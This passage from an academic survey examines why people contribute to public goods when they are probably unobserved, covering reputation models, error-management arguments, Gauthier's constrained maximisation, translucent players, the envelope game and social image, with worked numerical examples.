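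Punishment can make up for a low chance of being known. In Kim and Murase's model, donors can pay a cost to harm people of bad standing instead of merely refusing to help them. Suppose helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 2, while punishing costs the donor 0.5 and takes 4 from the target. Cooperation is then stable when q is above one sixth, compared with one half without punishment. The threat costs donors little because hardly anyone in a cooperative population has bad standing. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) similarly finds that when defection is hard to detect, the most efficient stable norms often include costly punishment.

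### Reputation in groups

A donor can refuse to help one person without affecting anyone else, whereas withholding a contribution to a public good hurts the whole group. Theorists have dealt with this difference either by linking the public good to a separate system of personal favours or by having players judge the group as a whole.

Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, take the first approach. In their model, a group plays a one-shot public-goods game and then several rounds of mutual aid. In each round, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can pay c to give that person b. Anyone who free-rode on the public good is in bad standing for life. Shunners contribute to the public good and then help only members in good standing.

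Mutual aid is worth (b − c)(n − 1)/n to each member per round, where n is the size of the group. If every attempt to help succeeds and another round follows with probability w, free-riding doesn't pay when

((n − 1)/n) × (b − c)/(1 − w) > C,

where C is the net cost of contributing. In the example of four players with $10 each, C is $6. If help costs $1 and is worth $2, mutual aid brings each member 75 cents a round, so it has to last more than eight rounds on average. If 5% of attempts to help fail by accident, it has to last about nine.

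Excluding free-riders in this way solves a common problem with punishment: people would rather leave its cost to others. Shunners save c each time they refuse to help a free-rider, and they keep their good standing. Occasional accidental failures to help strengthen their position, because Shunners save money by refusing the members who failed, while players who help everyone don't.

The condition doesn't include the value of the public good, so the threat of exclusion can also enforce a custom that takes more from each contributor than it gives the group, as Panchanathan and Boyd acknowledge.

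The model assumes that all members know everything the others have done. If the group learned of free-riding only with probability q, a free-rider would lose the value of mutual aid with that probability. With twenty rounds of aid on average, the loss in the example is $15, so free-riding is profitable only if q is below 6/15, or 40%.

Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that the model leaves out people who contribute to the public good but then refuse to help others. In a simplified version of the model, cooperation breaks down once such people enter the population. In the original model, however, a member who refuses to help someone in good standing loses their own standing until they help again, so the objection should be most serious when refusals go unnoticed.

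Panchanathan and Boyd themselves identify another difficulty. Shunners can't spread in a population of Reciprocators, who practise mutual aid but ignore whether people contributed to the public good. Shunners refuse to help Reciprocators for free-riding. Reciprocators still consider each other in good standing, so they refuse to help Shunners in return. Longer periods of mutual aid make this worse, because the few Shunners lose more by being excluded.

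Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021), in *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*, instead have players respond to the average reputation of their group and let them sit the game out for a small, certain payoff. Every player knows the others' records without error. Reputation alone raises contributions from about 20% to about 40% of actions, mainly because fewer players sit out, while free-riding hardly declines.

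*Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* models a population of 60 players who play in groups of ten and keep private opinions of one another. Members of a group see what each of them does. Each outsider has a 90% chance of seeing the game and misreads 5% of the actions they see. A player considers the rest of the group good if they think well of a large enough share of its members. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a group deserved a contribution, and so about whether someone who withheld one was a free-rider.

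The model includes free-riders, unconditional contributors and players who use one of eight norms that work well in two-person games. Cooperation does best when a moderate share of members must have good reputations for a group to count as good. If the required share is low, free-riders go unpunished, and if it is high, conditional contributors often withhold contributions and others wrongly condemn them for it. Four of the norms let people with bad reputations redeem themselves by withholding from a bad group. When the required share is 90%, hardly any group counts as good, and players using these norms come to regard more than 70% of habitual free-riders as good. The other four norms can sustain some cooperation even with a marginal return below 0.5 if the required share is moderate. However, the main analysis keeps the chance of being observed at 90%, so it provides little guidance for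 games that few people see.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports a much stricter rule. In its model, groups of three play a public-goods game, a randomly chosen observer judges each player, and the whole population adopts the verdict. Free-riding is again always stable. Of the combinations of norm and behaviour that sustain cooperation, 128 remain stable when the multiplier is only 1.1, meaning that a contributed dollar adds 10 cents to the group's wealth. In all 128, players contribute if both of the others are in good standing, and a player in good standing withholds if exactly one of the others is in bad standing. With a multiplier of 1.02, only 24 combinations remain stable.

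Shared opinions and small groups probably explain much of this difference. If players independently regard each fellow member as good 95% of the time, a player who contributes only when all the others seem good will contribute about 90% of the time in a group of three but only 63% of the time in a group of ten. When opinions are private, many of the others won't understand why that player held back.

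In two-person models of this kind, a population eventually recovers its good reputations however many it has lost. But under 12 of the 128 combinations, even with shared opinions, a population that starts with too few good reputations ends up with almost everyone having a bad one. People with bad reputations can't easily earn good ones there, either because they rarely meet enough good people at once or because the norm gives them no way to redeem themselves. Wei and colleagues find that populations don't get stuck this way if wrongly given bad reputations are not much more common than wrongly given good ones.

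## Error costs: why contributing can pay when one is probably unseen

Under the reputation models, a player has no reason to help in a meeting that will certainly stay secret. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that people never have that certainty, because two strangers can't rule out meeting again while both are alive and can only judge how likely it is. Someone who cooperates in what turns out to be a single meeting wastes one favour, but someone who defects at the start of a lasting relationship may lose every later exchange. Delton and colleagues conclude that natural selection should have favoured people who cooperate even when they will probably never see their partner again.

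Their models cover direct reciprocity, in which the partner returns the favour, and leave out onlookers. We therefore have to extend the argument to apply it to being observed in a public-goods game.

### The simulations

Each simulation has 500 agents, who play in pairs. Some pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and others play it for an uncertain number of rounds. In each round, an agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner a larger benefit b. Agents that choose to cooperate play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Agents that choose to defect do so in every round. Agents with higher payoffs tend to leave more offspring, which inherit their behaviour with occasional small mutations. Each simulation runs for 10,000 generations.

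Before playing, each agent sees a number that tends to be higher if the relationship will last. The numbers for single and repeated meetings come from two overlapping bell curves, so an agent can't be sure which kind of meeting it is in. In the first set of simulations, agents combine this number with the true share of single meetings to form the most accurate belief possible. The probability that an agent cooperates when it believes it is in a single meeting starts near zero and then evolves.

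In one example, b was 3, half of the pairs met only once, and agents who believed they were in a one-time meeting were wrong 16% of the time. These agents evolved to cooperate in 87% of the meetings they believed were one-time when repeated relationships lasted five rounds on average, and in 96% when they lasted ten. With clearer cues, this belief was wrong only 7% of the time, and agents cooperated in 47% of these meetings when relationships lasted ten rounds on average.

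In the second set, agents always act on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they need to conclude that a meeting is one-time can evolve. With b = 3 and the noisier cues, they evolved to cooperate in about 60% of one-time meetings and to defect in only 1% of repeated ones. These rates imply that they cooperated unless the chance of a lasting relationship was below about 8%.

Delton and colleagues also tested a harsher version, in which agents defected by accident 5% of the time and cooperative partners never forgave a defection. Cooperation in single meetings still generally evolved, and it dropped substantially only when 90% of meetings were single. Across the first set of simulations, the chance of another round explained about a third of the variation in how often agents cooperated despite believing that a meeting was single, while the clarity of the cues explained about 1%.

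### Checking the result by hand

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 16% chance that a relationship will last, for an average of ten rounds, and its partner plays tit-for-tat. With b = 3, cooperating earns 2 a round, or 20 over a lasting relationship. Defecting earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. In a single meeting, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

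0.16 × (20 − 3) − 0.84 × 1 ≈ +1.9.

Cooperating gives the agent a higher expected payoff, although the agent will probably regret it. A player who reasons "this is probably a single meeting, so I should defect" is treating a 16% chance of meeting again as zero. Expected-value reasoning gives the right answer as long as it includes that chance.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, derive a general version of this rule. If one mistake costs z times as much as the other, a player should act to avoid the costlier one whenever the chance of making it is above 1/(1 + z), leaving aside random slips. In the example, z is 17, so the threshold is 1/18, or about 6%. The threshold falls fastest when the asymmetry is small. It drops from 50% to 25% as z rises from 1 to 3, but only from 10% to 5% as z rises from 9 to 19. McKay and Efferson stress that a person can follow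 this rule with perfectly accurate beliefs. They compare it to a farmer setting the blower on a machine that separates wheat from chaff. If lost wheat costs more than leftover chaff, the farmer should turn the blower down, even if the machine then makes more mistakes overall. Similarly, Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, find that selection in models of this kind leads to the behaviour of an unbiased rational agent once the agents' psychology is specified precisely enough.

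The calculation above also assumed a cooperative partner. Let p be the chance that the relationship will last, h the chance that the partner cooperates if it does, c the cost of cooperating and δ the chance of another round. Rearranging the formula that Delton and colleagues give for an agent's best choice shows that cooperating pays when

p × h × (b − c) × δ/(1 − δ) > c.

The last factor on the left is the expected number of later rounds, which is nine in the example. When p is 16%, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner is cooperative at least 35% of the time. That threshold rises to about 80% when p is 7%. The gain from cooperating is then small even with a reliable partner, which may be why cooperation reached only 47% in that simulation.

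### From meeting again to being observed

Delton and colleagues say briefly that judgments about being unobserved are also uncertain, and that the unequal costs of mistakes should matter there too. They didn't simulate this. Their agents always see what their partners do and never play in groups. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, add that their results would have been stronger if agents could build reputations. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, explain that a mistake about being observed could be costly because a single witness can inform many people who weren't there through gossip.

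In the four-player example with V at $54, a player wastes $6 by contributing when unseen and loses a net $48 by free-riding when seen. The second mistake is eight times as costly, so the threshold chance of being seen is 1/(1 + 8), or about 11%. This equals q* because the expected-value rule already includes the unequal costs.

According to the error-cost argument, players should not just act on their best guess about whether they are being watched. Suppose that others observe half of a player's games, and that the player's guess about whether they are watching is right 80% of the time. The table gives the average loss per game under three rules, counting both the cost of contributing and the loss from being seen to free-ride.

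| Rule | V = $24 | V = $54 |
|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Contribute only if the hunch is "seen" | $5.40 | $8.40 |
| Always free-ride | $12.00 | $27.00 |

When V is $54, a player who follows the hunch makes the right choice in 80% of games, but loses more money than a player who always contributes and is right in only 50%. The hunch would have to be right at least 89% of the time to be worth following. When V is $24, it only has to be right 75% of the time, so the player does better by following it.

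Partners' behaviour matters more in a group than in a pair. Suppose each of the other three players has an 80% chance of being a conditional cooperator, and cooperation lasts only if all three are. The chance of that is 0.8³, or 51%. The expected loss from being seen then falls from $54 to about $28, and the threshold doubles to 22%. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, cites earlier models in which reciprocity quickly becomes less effective as groups grow. The expected loss falls less if it comes from outsiders who each decide separately whether to help the free-rider.

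### Forgiving partners

In the simulations, an agent that starts by defecting can never restore cooperation, because it keeps defecting and its partner copies it. The biologists McNally and Tanner objected that people are more flexible. As Raihani and Bshary explain it, a person who defects in the first round can start cooperating after learning that the relationship will continue, and a partner may forgive them. A person who opens with defection then loses much less.

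Suppose the agent in the hand calculation is repentant, so it defects against a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and cooperates from then on. It gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the second, when the partner retaliates, and then both cooperate. Because there is a 10% chance of no second round, the agent loses 1.7 on average from its mistake, instead of 17. At a 16% chance of a lasting relationship, the expected gain from cooperating at the start is 0.16 × 1.7 − 0.84, or about −0.6, so defecting first is now better. If the partner also overlooks a single defection, the agent does better by defecting once and then cooperating than by cooperating throughout, even in a relationship that is certain to last.

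In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accept that flexible strategies would weaken selection for cooperating at the start, but say that selection would still favour it. The hand calculation shows that this depends on the benefit, b. Against a tit-for-tat partner, opening with cooperation still has the higher payoff when b = 10, by about 0.4, but not when b = 3. They also reply that agents who defect first can't model the people they want to explain, who are generous on the first move. That is a fair reason for leaving such agents out of a description of behaviour, but a weaker one for leaving them out of an evolutionary model, where the question is whether generous agents would have outcompeted them.

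Zefferman reran Delton and colleagues' simulations. With the original strategies, he also found that cooperation in single meetings was common, but it was less common when agents who defected at first could repent. He calculated that when cues carry no information, so that agents know only how common single meetings are, tit-for-tat is stable against permanent defectors in about 85% of the original parameter combinations, but against repentant defectors in only 64%. In another version, some agents forgave a first defection, and agents who defected in the first round cooperated in the second but stopped for good if their partner then defected. Cooperation in single meetings almost disappeared under most parameter combinations, and agents came to defect in the first round even when they had strong evidence that the relationship would last.

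Delton and Krasnow (2014), in their commentary *An independent replication …*, reply that this last result agrees with their theory. If defecting first is the best way to start even a long relationship, then mistaking a long relationship for a single meeting does no harm, and their model also predicts defection. This logic is right, but it makes their conclusion depend on how people treat a partner who starts badly. Raihani and Bshary call for experiments on this point. Zimmermann and Efferson also find that cooperation in single meetings doesn't reliably evolve if agents can adjust as they learn how long a relationship will last.

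Forgiveness also raises the threshold in the public-goods game, as in the earlier example of a group that stops contributing for only three rounds. If the others resume as soon as the free-rider has contributed alone for one round, earning $4 instead of $16, V is only $10.80 and the threshold is 56%. A player who is probably unseen then does better by free-riding, unless being seen would also harm them outside the group.

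### Advice or explanation?

Delton and colleagues try to explain why people are generous in laboratory games, but their explanation is not necessarily a reason to be generous. Krasnow and Delton give the example of tipping in a foreign restaurant that one will never visit again. They compare such generosity to the human taste for calorie-rich food, which was useful when food was scarce and now contributes to obesity. Raihani and Bshary likewise argue that a tendency to help strangers could benefit people in everyday life, but not in an anonymous laboratory game played only once.

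A player who knows the chance of being seen has no reason to be extra cautious. If V is $54 and q is 5%, well below the threshold, a player who contributes anyway because being caught would be so expensive is counting the $54 twice, since the threshold already accounts for it.

One can never be certain of being unseen, but that alone doesn't justify contributing either. Delton and Krasnow imagine a tired traveller who refuses to share a taxi with a stranger at the airport, and finds the next day that the stranger is interviewing them for a job. Sharing would have been a small inconvenience, and the job was very valuable. But if the chance of such a coincidence is one in a thousand, the job has to be worth more than a thousand times the inconvenience to justify sharing on these grounds alone. In the public-goods example, a player with a 1% chance of being seen should contribute only if V is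 above $600.

The argument is useful for people who treat "probably unseen" as "unseen", or who tend to underestimate the chance of being seen. It also supports a rule for people who can't estimate q but know that V is large, which is to contribute unless they are almost certain that nobody will find out. If V is only two or three times the cost of contributing, people who follow that rule will contribute too often.

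As an explanation, the theory is hard to test, because people's own accounts may not reveal the beliefs they act on. Delton and colleagues suggest that a participant can sincerely report believing that a game is anonymous while a less conscious judgment leads them to act as if it might not be. McKay and Efferson show why behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. A person who contributes when probably unseen may be overestimating the chance of being seen, overestimating the loss, or wrongly supposing that there is anything to lose. What people do when the stakes or their privacy change is more informative. Raihani and Bshary cite experiments in which people cooperate less when their choices are private, or when they know that a relationship will soon end, so any tendency to play safe leaves room for adjustment. (They also note that experiments with pictures of watching eyes have had mixed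 results.)

The explanation also assumes that repeated meetings sustained cooperation in the evolutionary past, since otherwise defectors would have had little to lose. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) questions this assumption using simulations in which pairs took turns transferring money to each other, with every transfer doubling in value. Cooperation lasted when agents could respond only in simple ways, such as always giving a little more than they had received. It did not last when agents could also give more than they had received in response to small transfers and less in response to large ones. Once nearly everyone is generous, small differences in how people reciprocate hardly affect their payoffs, so the population drifts until agents who respond in this mixed way can spread. Less cooperative agents then replace them. Lengthening relationships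 from 100 rounds to 1,000 made little or no difference.

Cooperation within groups evolved in a model by Efferson and colleagues that combined repeated meetings with competition between groups. In their experiment in Papua New Guinea, people playing a single game reciprocated cooperatively with members of their own group and uncooperatively with outsiders, as the model predicts. If repeated meetings and competition between groups produced the tendency to play safe, people should show it more strongly towards their own group than towards outsiders.

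## Visible intentions: when others may see the plan to free-ride

People sometimes give away their plans before they act, so others can respond to the plan as well as the act. A neighbour who means to skip the street clean-up may sound evasive when asked about it, and the others may then stay at home too. Free-riding is less attractive if a visible plan to do it drives away the people whose contributions the free-rider hoped to share, and this can happen even in a one-shot game.

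Standard game theory assumes that when one player changes their choice, everyone else's choices stay the same. This rules out others seeing a plan to free-ride and responding to it. Philosophers and game theorists have dropped the assumption by supposing that others can see a person's general character, a late change of plan, or that the person stopped to calculate.

### Being known as a cooperator

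The philosopher David Gauthier developed the best-known version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), as an answer to the Fool, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. The Fool accepts that it is sensible to make agreements, but asks why anyone should keep one when breaking it would benefit them more. Hobbes relied on a powerful sovereign to punish offenders, but Gauthier wanted an answer that would persuade the Fool without the threat of punishment.

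Gauthier distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits them most given what the others do. A constrained maximiser does their part in a fair joint plan as long as they expect the others to do theirs, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. If people can tell the two apart, they will cooperate only with constrained maximisers, who may then end up better off.

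Gauthier's early version assumed that people could see one another's dispositions clearly. According to Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), Gauthier introduced translucency after the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out this assumption. Translucent people can judge one another's dispositions fairly accurately, but not with certainty. Some chance of being recognised isn't enough, because constrained maximisers also lose money when they trust the wrong person (Heath 1996, *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*).

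Take two players with $10 each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each earns $16 if both contribute and $10 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player earns $8 and the free-rider $18. Let f be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, R the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and X the chance that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit one of them. In all other meetings nobody contributes. The average earnings are

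constrained maximiser: 10 + fR × 6 − (1 − f)X × 2

straightforward maximiser: 10 + fX × 8.

The constrained maximiser earns more when

R/X > 8/6 + ((1 − f)/f) × 2/6.

Gauthier's general condition has the same form. The first fraction compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating, and the last compares the loss from being exploited with that same gain.

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who cooperate in 60% of their meetings with each other and are exploited in 20% of their meetings with straightforward maximisers. They earn $11.60 on average, and straightforward maximisers earn $10.80. If they were exploited in 40% of those meetings, they would earn $11.40 and straightforward maximisers $11.60. Mutual cooperation pays less in Gauthier's own example, so in an evenly divided population constrained maximisers do better only if their rate of cooperation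 with each other is more than three times the rate at which straightforward maximisers exploit them. They would meet this condition by cooperating in two thirds of their meetings with each other and being exploited in one fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximisers.

Constrained maximisers can tolerate more mistakes when there are more of them. In the dollar example, R/X has to be above 4.3 if they make up a tenth of the population, but only above 1.4 if they make up nine tenths. This is a problem if everyone is choosing a disposition at once. When R is three times X, becoming a constrained maximiser is advantageous only if more than one person in six is one already, so a population without any would stay that way. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for one person who joins a population of simple rule-followers,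 and not for a population in which everyone chooses rationally.

### Recognising cooperators in a group

As in the reputation models, a player can't withhold a public good from one suspect alone. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who agree not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects one rival of cheating can't take steroids against that rival and compete drug-free against the others, so a single suspect may be enough to undo the agreement. Excluding known free-riders is often no easier, since someone would have to keep them off a road or out of sight of a lighthouse.

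Recognition is also harder in a group. If half the population are constrained maximisers, the chance that a player's three partners are all constrained maximisers is one in eight. Even when all four players are, each has to judge the other three correctly, which makes twelve judgements. If each judgement is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve are right is 54%. If each is right 80% of the time, the chance is 7%.

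The players could relax their standards. In the example with four players and ρ = 0.4, if one free-rides, the three contributors earn $12 each, more than the $10 they would earn if nobody contributed. But the free-rider earns $22. Gauthier calls people who accept such terms broadly compliant and considers them easy to exploit. He argues that only narrow compliance is rational, meaning that people should cooperate only when the outcome is nearly fair and efficient. Players who follow his advice will often fail to cooperate because they doubt one member, but ignoring it would give that member a good reason to free-ride.

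### A rational disposition and a rational act

Suppose two constrained maximisers meet and correctly recognise each other. Each player's trustworthiness has already persuaded the other to contribute, so why shouldn't one of them free-ride and earn $18 instead of $16?

According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility a person can practically attain, and that once a person has it, it is rational to act on it. Critics mostly dispute that the rationality of the disposition carries over to the act. A shopkeeper known to chase every thief, however much trouble it takes, may rarely lose any stock. That is a good reason to be such a shopkeeper, but it doesn't follow that chasing a thief across town for a $5 umbrella is worthwhile.

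The objection also threatens the benefits of the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if the player would do better by ignoring it. If people can foresee that a player will reconsider at the last moment, they won't trust the player.

Gauthier replies that rational people can reflect on how they make decisions and change it. He argues that a constrained maximiser doesn't reopen the question of what pays best once they are dealing with a cooperative partner. Someone who would reopen it is a straightforward maximiser, even if they believe otherwise, and others will often notice. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, defends the cooperative act more directly. If following a plan through leaves someone better off than any plan they would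 later abandon, that is itself a reason to carry it out.

Uzan-Milofsky objects that people whose interest conflicts with the group's will naturally follow their own, and that calculating the long-run advantages can't change their motives. The objection seems right about a single choice. A player who has already secured the other's contribution and will never be found out ends up $2 richer by free-riding, and calling the cooperative disposition rational doesn't change that. Gauthier's argument is stronger as advice about what kind of person to become, provided that the disposition lasts when free-riding would earn more.

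The distinction matters less for someone designing a player in advance. The philosopher Peter Danielson studies players that are computer programs, each able to read the other's code. One of his rules is to cooperate only when the other player would cooperate in response but would defect if the program defected. The program can't reconsider unless its designer lets it, so the designer only has to ask which rule earns the most. Firms and governments may resemble these programs somewhat more than individuals do, because they often have to deliberate in public.

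### Translucent players

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) models players who care only about money but believe that others may notice a change of plan in time to react. The model assumes no special kind of rationality. Each player starts out intending to contribute and has two beliefs about every other player. β is the chance that the other will contribute if they notice nothing. α is the chance that the other will detect a switch to free-riding, in which case they free-ride too.

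A player who contributes expects β(N − 1) of the others to contribute as well. A player who switches expects only (1 − α)β(N − 1), so the switch drives away αβ(N − 1) contributors on average. For an endowment of 1, each of them was worth ρ to the player, while free-riding saves 1 − ρ. Contributing is therefore rational exactly when

αβρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ.

In the four-player example, free-riding saves the player $6 and each lost contributor costs them $4, so they should contribute if switching to free-riding would drive away more than 1.5 people on average. With three others, this means αβ has to be above 0.5. A player who is 90% sure of each of the others should contribute only if they believe each has at least a 56% chance of noticing the switch. With twenty players and the same ρ, αβ only has to be above about 0.08, so a 9% chance of noticing is enough.

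This loss adds to any loss from being seen afterwards. If V is $24 and q is 10%, a free-rider already expects to lose $2.40 later, so the expected loss from driving away contributors has to be only $3.60. With four players, αβ then has to be above 0.3 instead of 0.5.

The advantage of large groups depends on ρ and α staying the same as the group grows. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 instead, ρ falls and the required αβ rises, from 0.25 for two players to 0.5 for four and about 0.61 for twenty. α may also fall, because people in a crowd may pay less attention to any one member. If a switch would drive away only one person however large the group, free-riding would always be more profitable in this example.

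Capraro and Halpern show that the theory matches several patterns in earlier experiments, assuming the population includes people with every combination of α and β. Contributions to public goods rise with the marginal return and with the number of players. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the condition is αβb > c, people cooperate more when the cost of helping, c, is lower or the benefit, b, is higher. In the traveller's dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical luggage, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. Claims fall as the bonus grows. When firms compete on price and the cheapest makes the sale, high prices are harder to maintain with more firms or a higher minimum price.

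Most of the rival theories Capraro and Halpern consider fail to predict at least one of these patterns. For example, a well-known model of people who dislike unequal outcomes makes no clear prediction about group size in public-goods games. But a theory by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin predicts all of them. It assumes that people care about their own earnings, the group's total and the worst-off member. In a large group with a fixed ρ, a contributed dollar adds more to the total, so people who care about the total give more. We therefore can't tell from these patterns whether people contribute because they fear detection or because they want others to do well.

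To separate the theories, Capraro and Halpern point to a game in which a player either gains a sum that a stranger loses or loses it so that the stranger gains. The total is the same either way, so Charness and Rabin's theory gives no positive reason to choose the loss, yet about one person in six preferred it. Their theory has difficulty explaining this result, but the idea that others may detect a player's plan doesn't explain it either, because the stranger has no move to make. Capraro and Halpern have to add the assumption that people expect their social group to find out and approve.

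Better evidence comes from a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. About 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't know. Translucent players should also defect more when they know the other's choice, because a change of plan can't affect a choice that has already been made. Shafir and Tversky's explanation is that people act as if their choice could influence the other player's, even though they know it can't. Capraro and Halpern suggest that their account may be a way to formalise this one.

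### A false belief in the laboratory

Players in most experiments sit at separate computers and never learn who the others are. Nobody can detect a change of plan, so α is really zero and the condition for contributing can't hold. Capraro and Halpern concede that a belief in translucency is "arguably inappropriate" there. They argue that people bring the belief from everyday life, where others often can detect their intentions. In support, they cite experiments by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies.

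Gilovich's liars had an audience that might have caught them, so it is a large step from them to strangers at computers. In the four-player game, a player must also think each of the others is more likely than not to notice the plan to free-ride, which seems unlikely in an anonymous laboratory. The theory is more plausible for large groups, where a faint suspicion of being noticed is enough, or as one reason for contributing among others. Capraro and Halpern also expect several factors to be at work. They had not measured α, and call for experiments that would.

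A mistaken belief of this kind could last a long time, because people who always contribute never find out what would happen if they didn't. In a longer version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern define an equilibrium in which everyone is right about how often others cooperate, and cooperation survives because of what players believe would happen if they switched. Those beliefs explain why people might contribute, but they don't give a player who knows that the others can't see a switch any reason to do so.

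### Cooperating without looking

People also judge one another by how they reach a decision. A friend who agrees to help at once seems more reliable than one who first asks how long it will take, even if both help. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) explain this with a two-person game in *Cooperate without looking*. The Harvard Gazette's *Playing the 'envelope game'* (2015) describes the game for general readers.

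In each round, one player receives a sealed envelope containing the amount they could gain by defecting. They decide whether to look inside and then whether to cooperate. The partner sees both decisions and either continues the relationship or ends it. Let a be the player's gain from cooperating in a round, δ the chance of another round, L a small temptation, H a large one and p the chance that the temptation is small. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

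a/(1 − δ) > pL + (1 − p)H.

The left side is the value of the whole relationship, including the current round. The right side is the player's average gain from defecting once, after which the partner leaves. The partner also leaves if the player looks.

Suppose a is $6 and δ is 0.9, so the relationship is worth $60. The envelope contains $10 nine times out of ten and $200 otherwise, an average of $29. A player who hasn't looked does better by cooperating. A player who has looked would cooperate when the envelope holds $10 but defect when it holds $200. If the partner gains $6 from each act of cooperation and loses $100 from a defection, this player costs the partner $4.60 a round on average, so the partner is better off leaving.

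Looking matters only when the large temptation is worth more than the relationship. If the largest envelope held $50, a player who looked would still cooperate, and the partner would have no reason to object to the looking. If it held more than $510, the average temptation would exceed $60, so even a player who hadn't looked would defect.

This game avoids Gauthier's difficulty with the act because, given what the player knows, cooperating pays $60 and defecting pays $29. The player needs no special disposition to override self-interest at the last moment, but does have to resist opening the envelope. Hoffman and colleagues also find that cooperating without opening it can emerge through learning or evolution, without anyone working out the strategy.

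Similar reasoning can apply to the chance of being observed. Suppose that a player in the four-player game, with V at $24, has a 5% chance of being seen in half of games and a 55% chance in the other half. A player who never checks the chance faces an average of 30%, above the 25% threshold, and should contribute. A player who checks can free-ride when the chance is 5%, saving $4.80 each time after allowing for the risk of being seen, or $2.40 per game on average. But anyone who notices the checking learns that the player will free-ride when observation is unlikely. If they respond by withdrawing the same $24 of future benefits, checking leaves the player worse off on average when the chance that they notice it is above 10%. The expected-value rule still holds, but it has to include the expected loss from being seen checking.

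Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, extend the argument to a game played once, where people who don't look are more attractive partners. Not looking helps only if the partner chooses whether to take part after seeing whether the player looked, and if the player has a reason to cooperate without looking. In a public-goods game where ρ is always below 1, a selfish player has no such reason, because the average of ρ is also below 1. Not looking would help if ρ were 1.2 in four games out of five and 0.4 in the fifth. The average would then be 1.04, so a selfish player who doesn't look would contribute every time, while one who looks would free-ride when ρ is 0.4.

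### Faking it

All these arguments give free-riders a reason to imitate contributors. Chiotis, in *Morals by Convention*, notes that an agent may pretend to have a cooperative disposition. If straightforward maximisers in Gauthier's game became perfect imitators, they would exploit constrained maximisers as often as constrained maximisers cooperated with each other, so R/X would be 1. In the dollar example, the ratio must exceed 1.33 even when nearly everyone is honest, and the threshold is always above 1, because exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one.

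In the envelope game, an imitator who peeks unnoticed in one round expects $20 from the chance of a large envelope, $5.40 from cooperating otherwise and $48.60 from the rest of the relationship. The total is $74, compared with $60 for not looking. The partner would have to notice at least 29% of such peeks to make peeking unprofitable.

Gauthier expects people to become better at recognising one another's dispositions, and the benefits of cooperation give honest people a motive to improve. But free-riders also have a motive to become better actors, and Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier doesn't explain how the skill of recognising them would develop. A more promising reply is that sincere commitment may take less effort than constant pretence, especially for people who deal with the same acquaintances for years. This does little to protect people from free-riders in a single meeting with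 strangers.

*Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) examines the British game show *Golden Balls*, whose finalists talk face to face and then choose in secret whether to split a jackpot or try to steal it. Players cooperated less with contestants who had lied earlier in the show, but only if the lie was of a certain type. Laughter and promises were reliable signs that a contestant would cooperate, though the other player didn't necessarily pick up on them. Physical contact was associated with less cooperation. Intentions do show to some extent, but at least in this setting a player who planned to steal had a fair chance of getting away with it.

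## Social image: wanting to be thought well of

In the theories so far, observers matter because they might respond, for example by withholding help or free-riding in return. But people may also care what others think of them for its own sake. If so, a player has a reason to contribute in front of strangers they will never meet again, even though q, the chance of being seen by people who can respond, is zero.

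The expected-value rule can include this motive. Let I be the value to a player of looking like a contributor instead of a free-rider, and s the chance that anyone learns of their choice. Contributing is worthwhile when qV + sI exceeds its cost. In the four-player example, with V at $24 and q at 10%, a player whose choice the others are certain to see should contribute if looking good to them is worth more than $3.60. The value of I depends on what observers conclude from a contribution.

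### What observers conclude

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, assume that people differ in how much they care about a cause and how much they care about money. Observers can't see either trait, so they estimate both from what a person gives. The image reward for giving is

x × (γ_a × estimated generosity − γ_y × estimated greed),

where γ_a and γ_y measure how much the person minds about each estimate. The factor x is the visibility of the act, which combines the probability that others observe it, the number who hear of it and how long they remember. Bénabou and Tirole allow the reward to be purely emotional or to come from the material value of a good name.

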